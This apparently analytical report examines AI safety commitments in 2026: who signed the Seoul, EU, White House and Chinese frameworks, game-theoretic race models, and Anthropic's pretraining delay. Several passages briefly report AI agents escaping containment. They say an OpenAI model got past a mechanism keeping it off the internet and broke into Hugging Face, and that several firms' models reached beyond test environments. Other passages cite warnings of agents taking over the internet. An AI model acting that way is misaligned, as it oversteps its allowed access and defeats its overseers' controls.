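Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere and that the race between companies is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry write its own rules. When Amodei published his plan, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf thinks every part of the plan would benefit the company.

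Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, comparing them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company's employees will eventually apply for jobs there, while evaluators paid about the same as employees would depend on money from the company's own backers. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

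Amodei had written in the same essay that society must have a say in how people use AI, and had asked governments to require other companies to admit evaluators too. In November he went further and outlined legislation. Legislation would give elected politicians the final decision, which answers part of Karpf's complaint but not his charge that Anthropic favours rules that give it an advantage over competitors.

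That charge is a reason to examine the rules closely, but it doesn't show that they are bad. Britain, which had the world's largest navy, gained a great deal from the ban on privateering, yet other countries still found the ban worth accepting. A company asked to follow Anthropic's rules can fairly object that nobody elected Anthropic. Its objection would be much weaker if Congress passed the same rules after hearing from the company's critics and competitors. Chinese developers could still object, because they have no say in American law either.

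## Who stays outside the AI safety frameworks?

Few AI developers stay outside every safety framework. Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models, but it signed commitments in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House in 2026. The Chinese developer DeepSeek signed none of these, though it signed a set of Chinese commitments. The table shows where the main developers stood in autumn 2026.

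| Developer | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU code, safety chapter (2025) | White House accord (2026) | Chinese industry commitments (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes, but not the other chapters | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral (France) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
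| Zhipu (China) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek (China) | No | No | No | Yes |

### What twenty companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain. Each promised to decide in advance how much severe risk from its models would be intolerable, and to publish a policy explaining that limit and how it would stay below it. The policies were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below its limit.

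The sixteen included most of the leading American developers, along with companies from France, Canada, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Nvidia and Magic from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba never joined. DeepSeek may not have refused, since it was little known outside China in 2024 and the hosts may not have approached it.

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a policy by December 2025, according to METR's comparison of such documents. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished it six months later. The comparison did not include 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, though some of them may have published a policy since. As of December 2025, then, two in five signatories appeared to have signed without following through.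 About the same share of biological weapons treaty members skip their yearly reports.

Some of the eight matter more than others. Inflection had already lost most of its staff to Microsoft when it signed, and IBM and Samsung do not build models near the frontier. Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu are more worrying because they release capable open-weight models.

A company that has published a safety policy can still raise its limits and say that it kept its promise, because each company sets its own limits. Nobody is responsible for judging whether the promise was kept. When Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pledges to pause, the other signatories had no procedure for objecting, whereas members of the chemical weapons ban could at least take away Syria's vote.

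### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act binds any company offering a general-purpose AI model in Europe. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they are obeying the Act. The code has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The code's safety chapter applies only to the makers of the most advanced models. They must write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. They must also assess dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control, in most cases let independent evaluators test their models, and report serious incidents. These requirements go further than the Seoul commitments, and the AI Office reads the results.

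More than 25 firms had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by early August 2025. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets, TechInformed reported. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and said that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. xAI accepted the safety and security chapter but called other parts of the code "overreach".

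xAI's partial refusal has little to do with safety. It must find another way to show that it meets the law on transparency and copyright, but it accepted the chapter on severe risks in full. Meta turned down that chapter as well. Meta does not reject European codes on principle, however, because the European Commission lists it among the signatories of a separate code, from 2026, on marking AI-generated content.

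In April 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 companies that had signed the whole code. By September, the Commission listed 21. Eight small organisations had gone and one had joined, while every leading developer that had signed was still listed. The drop therefore made almost no difference to safety, and Meta's absence matters more than those of the eight combined.

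No major Chinese developer appears on either list. The AI Act applies to Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, whether or not they sign the code. Signing makes dealings with the European regulator easier, but a company with few European customers has little to gain from that.

### What refusing the code has meant

According to Euronews (2025), the European Commission said that companies that did not sign the GPAI Code of Practice could expect more scrutiny. The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promised to make enforcement more predictable for signatories by focusing on whether they followed the code. Both the threat and the reward were modest for the first year, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

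That changed on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the AI Office still prefers to start with technical talks and will use these powers where talks are not enough.

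Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and expected companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its chapters in some other way. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, and that these companies had either failed to publish the required summary of their training data or ignored informal enquiries.

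The EU sent requests for information on safety and transparency measures to AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, would not name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta or DeepSeek was among them. She said some developers received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. This suggests a company's willingness to talk may matter as much as its signature, although the companies that signed probably also talk the most.

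The scrutiny promised for holdouts has, at least in public, fallen on two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. By October, the AI Office was looking into both after their AI agents hacked other companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which also notes that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in late November the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents.

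That is reasonable, since these two have some of the most capable models and had just had serious incidents. The AI Office also has to choose its targets. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office has 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. If it does, a holdout with a weaker model may attract less attention than a signatory with a stronger one.

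### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a lunch hosted by President Trump. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

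- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the company should make sure that its models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
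- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, the text creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties. It also has no timetable, so a company that has not yet appointed an auditor has not broken it. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

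Zuckerberg came up with the idea. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico, traces the idea to a conversation he had with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to him at a state dinner for President Xi. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang, who helped gather support, and sent round a draft before the lunch. Two of Politico's five sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text, so Zuckerberg was its main author but not its only one. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

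Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch, but their companies did not sign the accord. Both companies had already accepted the Seoul commitments and the whole of the European code, so not signing does not suggest that they dislike safety promises in general. It probably makes very little difference to what they do.

### Did weak terms buy the signatures?

So far, the accord has not made companies depart very far from what they would have done without it, which is the test Downs and colleagues would apply. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. A promise that mostly describes current practice is easy for everyone to sign, and this one's main author was the head of the company that had refused the European code.

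The outside audit could be an exception. Deutscher notes that leading developers already have controls to stop their models from launching cyberattacks, but that these sometimes fail. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. A capable auditor might find such a weakness before a model does. But the accord does not specify what the auditor may see, and a company could choose an auditor that asks few questions.

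Weak wording doesn't fully explain who signs what. The Seoul commitments required more on paper, including a promise not to build a model that a company could not make safe enough, yet twenty companies accepted them, including Meta and xAI. Meta refused the European code, the only one of the three backed by a regulator. Companies may therefore care less about how demanding a promise sounds than about whether anyone can enforce it. One refusal is thin evidence, though, and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all accepted the European code's safety chapter.

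The accord could still do harm if it takes the place of something stronger. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it makes self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of safety failures. Amodei, who had called for a slowdown earlier that month, told reporters it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg also called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as if nothing more were needed. If Congress agrees with Sacks, the six-signature accord will have made a binding rule less likely.

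### What Chinese developers have promised at home

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, protect their data and computer systems, be more open about what their models can and cannot do, and study the risks of more advanced AI.

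The Chinese commitments overlap considerably with those Western companies accepted in Seoul, and Zhipu signed both. The main difference is that companies signing the Chinese commitments do not promise to set a risk limit in advance and stop if they cannot stay below it. That promise was the most demanding part of the Seoul text, though Western developers have not held to it very firmly.

Chinese developers also face binding rules from their own government. Since August 2023, these rules have applied to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. The rules cover privacy, discrimination and, above all, political content. They contain much less about biological weapons or loss of control. They also offer little protection to people abroad who download a Chinese open-weight model and run it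 themselves.

DeepSeek is therefore regulated, but it doesn't belong to anything that would stop it from releasing a dangerous model. How much that matters today depends partly on how far it trails the best American developers. Western governments could try to bring it into a common framework, but the companies behind the White House accord wrote it among themselves at a lunch, and no Chinese developer could have expected to be invited.

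### Governments that would not sign

About 60 governments and international bodies, including China and India, signed the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. The statement called for AI to be open, inclusive, safe and sustainable. The United States and Britain declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security.

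A missing signature may reveal little about a government's work on AI safety. Britain counts as a holdout if judged only by its refusal to sign the Paris statement, but its AI Security Institute went on testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, which hardly any of the signatories were able to do. By almost any measure of effort, Britain was doing more than most of them.

A year later, in New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed another declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. It relied on voluntary initiatives and placed no limits on developers. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He could endorse the declaration because it involved no such governance. In this case, the declaration seems to have gained wider support by requiring less of the countries that endorsed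 it.

Refusals have been more serious over military AI. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, under which governments should test such systems properly and keep people accountable for them. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed it, but China, Russia and India have not. In September 2024 about 60 governments, including the United States, backed a non-binding plan at a summit on military AI in Seoul. China attended but did not back the plan.

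Support had shrunk by the next such summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to put themselves at a disadvantage against their adversaries.

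The states with the most to give up stayed outside these frameworks, as happened with the landmine and nuclear weapons bans, even though the frameworks are not binding. The two biggest military AI powers refused to endorse even general principles. Their refusal makes a binding treaty look distant, though by itself it changes little about what either military is allowed to do.

### Do the companies that sign behave better?

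The Future of Life Institute published its latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six categories, using mostly public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios. The industry scored lowest on existential safety, which covers how companies would keep control of very powerful systems.

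Companies that had signed more safety commitments did not always do better. DeepSeek's grade may fit what one would expect from a holdout, since it had signed none of the Western commitments. But Meta, the best-known holdout from the European code, did better than both xAI and Mistral. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments and the code's safety chapter, and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments and the whole code. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

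These grades partly reflect how much each company disclosed. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI were among the four companies that did not answer the survey, so the reviewers had less information about them. Several reviewers were researchers or advocates who already had serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add the controls that suit them. It also argued that independent experts can examine open models, and that these models keep a few companies from deciding what is safe for everyone.

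Mistral's reply is a partly fair complaint about grading, but it does not explain why METR's December 2025 comparison included no safety policy from Mistral. A company can release its models openly and still publish the safety policy it promised in Seoul.

A more detailed test covered an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from fifteen companies in 2023. Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks, protect their models' trained parameters, and report publicly on what their models can do.

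Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, presented at a 2025 conference on AI ethics. They searched for evidence each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

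| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The study gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government.

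A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company broke a commitment. Most commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep some security arrangements secret. Other scores were too generous. Several companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce them. Some commitments also suited their signatories poorly, since a company that trains few models of its own has few to protect.

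The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that followed two months later. The later group had almost as much time to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. Fuhrmann and Lupu faced the same difficulty in studying the nuclear treaty. Wang and colleagues' study also includes no companies that refused to sign, so it cannot show whether signing changed anyone's conduct.

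Public records of accidents have a similar bias, because they can make companies that disclose more seem more dangerous. Before signing the accord, three of its signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. A developer that has reported no such incidents may have better controls, or it may not have checked.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done to meet each commitment and which of those steps they would not have taken otherwise. The White House accord requires auditors, but the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

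## Can leading AI developers slow down while a rival does not?

None of the voluntary AI frameworks limits how fast a developer may improve its models. A promise to slow down would be especially vulnerable to holdouts, because a rival gains ground every week the members wait. Economists and computer scientists have modeled this problem as a race. It became a practical question in September 2026, when the heads of four leading developers said they wanted to slow down.

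### Why a close rival makes a leader careless

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model developers competing to be the first to build an extremely powerful AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model's equations.

Each developer has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the developer wins. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. *Enmity*, e, measures how much developers hate to lose. If e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0.4, it is 40% as bad.

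Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing less than s − Δ, and winning is then worth less than s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/e), or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), it accepts an 80% chance of disaster. With the same lead, the chance falls to 50% if enmity is 0.4 and to zero if enmity is 0.2.

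More competitors lower safety because they narrow the gap between the two most capable developers. If n developers' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, that gap averages 1/(n + 1). With full enmity, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two developers, 83% with five and 91% with ten. The risk is smaller when safety precautions slow developers only a little compared with the differences in capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, it falls to 42% with two developers and 67% with five. Armstrong and colleagues also found that developers who know one another's capabilities can create more risk than developers who don't.

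A holdout that is far behind changes nothing in this model, since the leader responds only to the runner-up. A close holdout can win the race, but the leader's commitment to safety may still reduce the danger. Suppose the leader binds itself to full safety and the only holdout trails it by 0.2 in capability. The holdout can win with a safety level just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster is about 20%, compared with 80% if both had raced. A second holdout would undo this benefit, because the two holdouts would race each other. If their capabilities differ by 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90%.

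This assumes that the holdout fears disaster as much as anyone and knows how to prevent one. The model also ends when somebody wins, but in the real world, careless developers would still be trying to catch up with a careful winner.

### How one reckless player changes the others

A race with many rounds gives players time to react to each other. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race, in which players choose between safe and unsafe development. In its main example, unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast and avoid the cost of precautions, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. Players are always safe, never safe or conditionally safe, which means that they start out safe but stop being safe if anyone in the group was unsafe in the previous round.

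In a group of four conditionally safe players and one reckless player, the four play safely in the first round, and nobody does after that. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is similar because it applies only if all relevant competitors are careful.

Players in the model tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Suppose winning the race matters far more than income along the way. Players then earn more on average if everyone is safe, provided that the risk of a setback is above 33%. But safe development spreads only if that risk is above 78% with two players, 88% with three, 94% with five and 98% with ten. The threshold is higher for larger groups because they are more likely to include a reckless player, who then wins.

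In such a short race, the conditional players' threat to become unsafe does not lower these thresholds, because the reckless player still takes the prize. The threat does discourage unsafe development in a long race, where players depend on their income along the way. The 33% figure is based only on a comparison of the developers' earnings, so it does not show how much risk the public should accept.

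### What people and AI models did in a race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), AI models played a two-player race that people had played in an earlier experiment. In each round, a player who acts safely moves forward one step and earns 1.0 points if the rival is also safe, or 0.6 if the rival is unsafe. A player who acts unsafely moves 1.5 steps and earns 2.4 points against a safe rival, or 2.0 against an unsafe one. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, which players share if they tie.

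Unsafe play earns more in any single round, so the only reason to play safe is the risk of a setback. A winner that played unsafely in every round has a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. The risk is proportionally smaller for a winner that played unsafely in only some rounds, and a loser always keeps what it has earned. The table gives a player's average earnings in a nine-round race.

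| Player's strategy against rival's | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe against always safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Always unsafe against always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always safe against always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe against always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe once against always safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |

At a 60% risk, always playing safe earns more than always playing recklessly if the rival is safe, but much less if the rival is reckless. A player who is always safe is also easy to exploit. A single unsafe round puts the other player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the prize at little risk unless the safe player responds in kind.

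People made unsafe choices 56% of the time over the first five rounds. The averages for the seven AI models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People also varied far more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted most of the games into eleven patterns and found all eleven among the human players, but only two in Claude Opus 5's games.

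The rival's previous move best predicted a person's choice, which fits the idea of players who act safely if their rival does. It also best predicted Claude Sonnet 5's choices, but GPT-5-nano's choices were more closely linked to how far ahead or behind it was. In races of three to five OpenAI models, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

Some models may not have understood the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round had changed the race only 22% of the time. The models' percentages are therefore weak evidence about strategy and not a forecast of what companies would do.

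The game also leaves out much of what matters in a real race. A setback harms only the winner that caused it. Players can't negotiate, inspect each other or ask a government to step in, and an unsafe player learns nothing from a safe one. Both players know exactly who is ahead.

### How far behind are the outsiders?

Real developers can only estimate the capability gap. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A Claude model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

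The true gap is larger if the leaders had stronger unreleased models, as Raschka notes, and smaller if Chinese developers were also holding back their best work.

Open-weight models trail further in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives that estimate for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model when the research group Epoch AI made the comparison in October. Its developer, Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Seoul commitments. Despite this lag, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in a controlled test the model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users.

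The gap may also be closing. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which favours open models, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But the trends may not last, because a new closed model can suddenly widen the gap.

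How long a developer can slow down without losing its lead depends on who else slows down. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's general index in October. On that measure, Anthropic had no lead that would let it slow down alone without falling behind. If all the leading American developers slowed down together, they could wait until the nearest developer outside the group caught up.

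### How much waiting a lead allows

If a leader stops completely while its rival continues at the usual pace, a 93-day lead allows one 93-day wait before the rival catches up. If the leader waits before every new generation of models, each wait uses up part of the lead. The table shows how many full waits each lead allows. The longest lead shown, 12 months, is the upper end of Amodei's estimate, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models.

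| Wait in each generation | 93-day lead | 6.5-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6 | 14 | 26 |
| 6 weeks | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 60 days | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 90 days | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If a new generation arrived every three months, a developer with a 93-day lead could wait 14 days at each generation for about a year and a half. If it waited 90 days instead, the first wait would use up almost all of its lead.

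If the leader keeps doing research while it waits, its lead shrinks by less than the length of the wait. But the lead runs out sooner if the rival speeds up, for example because the leader's customers or researchers move to the rival.

### Followers may slow down too

Rivals learn from leaders, so they may slow down when the leaders do. They read published methods and can see which ideas work before spending money on them. They can also train a model on a leader's outputs, a technique called *distillation*. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers have a way to report such attacks to a government agency.

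These followers free ride on the leaders' research, much as holdouts free ride on members' restraint. If a follower moves at half its usual speed while the leader waits, a 93-day lead lasts 186 days. In practice, the follower might keep its usual pace at first by copying what the leader had already released, and slow down only once it had nearly caught up. The leader would then lose most of its lead but might not fall far behind.

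Raschka's figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. Copying would keep the gap to a few months, but so would similar growth in every developer's computing power and skill.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Chinese developers had started to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder. Moonshot's record doesn't support this. Its Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

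### The September call and the replies to it

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated worldwide pause or slowdown (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 AI workers asked the US government to help pace the technology. By early September there had been some temporary slowdowns. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

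Amodei published his own call on 12 September and gave two reasons for it. AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

Three rivals backed him the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed soon afterwards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction that evening but said the details needed work.

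President Trump said slowing down would give China an advantage. Two days after the essay, he called its premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*).

Meta and Nvidia are not among the backers that Berkowitz names. Zuckerberg had already warned in August against delaying American releases. In July, Nvidia and Microsoft had led an open letter urging the administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. OpenAI signed it after a short delay, but Anthropic did not sign. The letter came before Amodei's call, but it shows that Nvidia was worried about a different danger. Later in September, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed.

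China's government and state media attacked the terms of the September call and offered no slowdown of their own. Chinese observers had already questioned Anthropic's motives in June. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion days before it proposed a pause.

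David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know the call to slow down had been a bid for regulation that suited them, or an election stunt.

### What Anthropic's delay changed

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to work such as alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according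 to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

Anthropic could afford to delay training its latest model. Eleven days earlier, it had raised $81 billion in the largest public share offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

A six-week delay to pretraining equals 45% of the 93-day gap between the best open-weight model and the leaders, but it probably sets Anthropic back far less than that. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the training run can start with better methods and make up much of the lost time.

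If that estimate is right, the delay hardly reduces Anthropic's lead, but it also gives the rest of the world almost no extra time. The delay's main value would have to come from making the model safer and better protected. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic would have been doing other work at this point in its normal cycle anyway. Outsiders have little information to rule that out.

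The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60–90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5–5 months. A delay of 3.5–5 months would use up a 93-day lead but not a six-month one. The estimated delays are all medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

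### Four views of restraint

Trump and Sacks think restraint is futile while China continues. A pause makes people safer only if the danger comes from the developer that pauses. If a Chinese developer three months behind is going to build the same dangerous system, American restraint means a less careful developer builds it first. Restraint also weakens defence, because whoever has the best model can find and repair software flaws before an enemy exploits them. A three-month lead may be too short for safety researchers to finish anything useful, and a leader that uses it up can't get it back.

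This argument treats China's pace as fixed, although Chinese developers learn from American ones. It also assumes the winner can control what it builds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, any disaster comes from the winner, and a leader that cuts safety to stay ahead makes disaster more likely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who have long warned about AI, think nobody could control a superintelligent system. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can choose a system's goals precisely or check them reliably. They expect that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would defeat any attempt to stop it, leaving its makers no second try, regardless of which country built it or how careful the developer had been.

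They conclude that only an enforced worldwide ban is safe. They want international monitoring of even small collections of advanced chips, and would accept military force as a last resort against a country that defied the ban. If they are right about control, one holdout is enough to kill everyone, members' precautions are useless unless the members also stop building, and no partial measure is sufficient. But their claim about control is very hard to test before such a system exists.

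Lifland shares some of their pessimism but would act differently if talks failed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause first to show China that the United States was serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would continue development as slowly as possible without losing the race. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good.

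Amodei believes that leading developers can make good use of their lead, and he counts on a careful leader's example to influence its rivals. He argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, and that today's models are finally worth studying for safety research. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made as little sense as trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He now says that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

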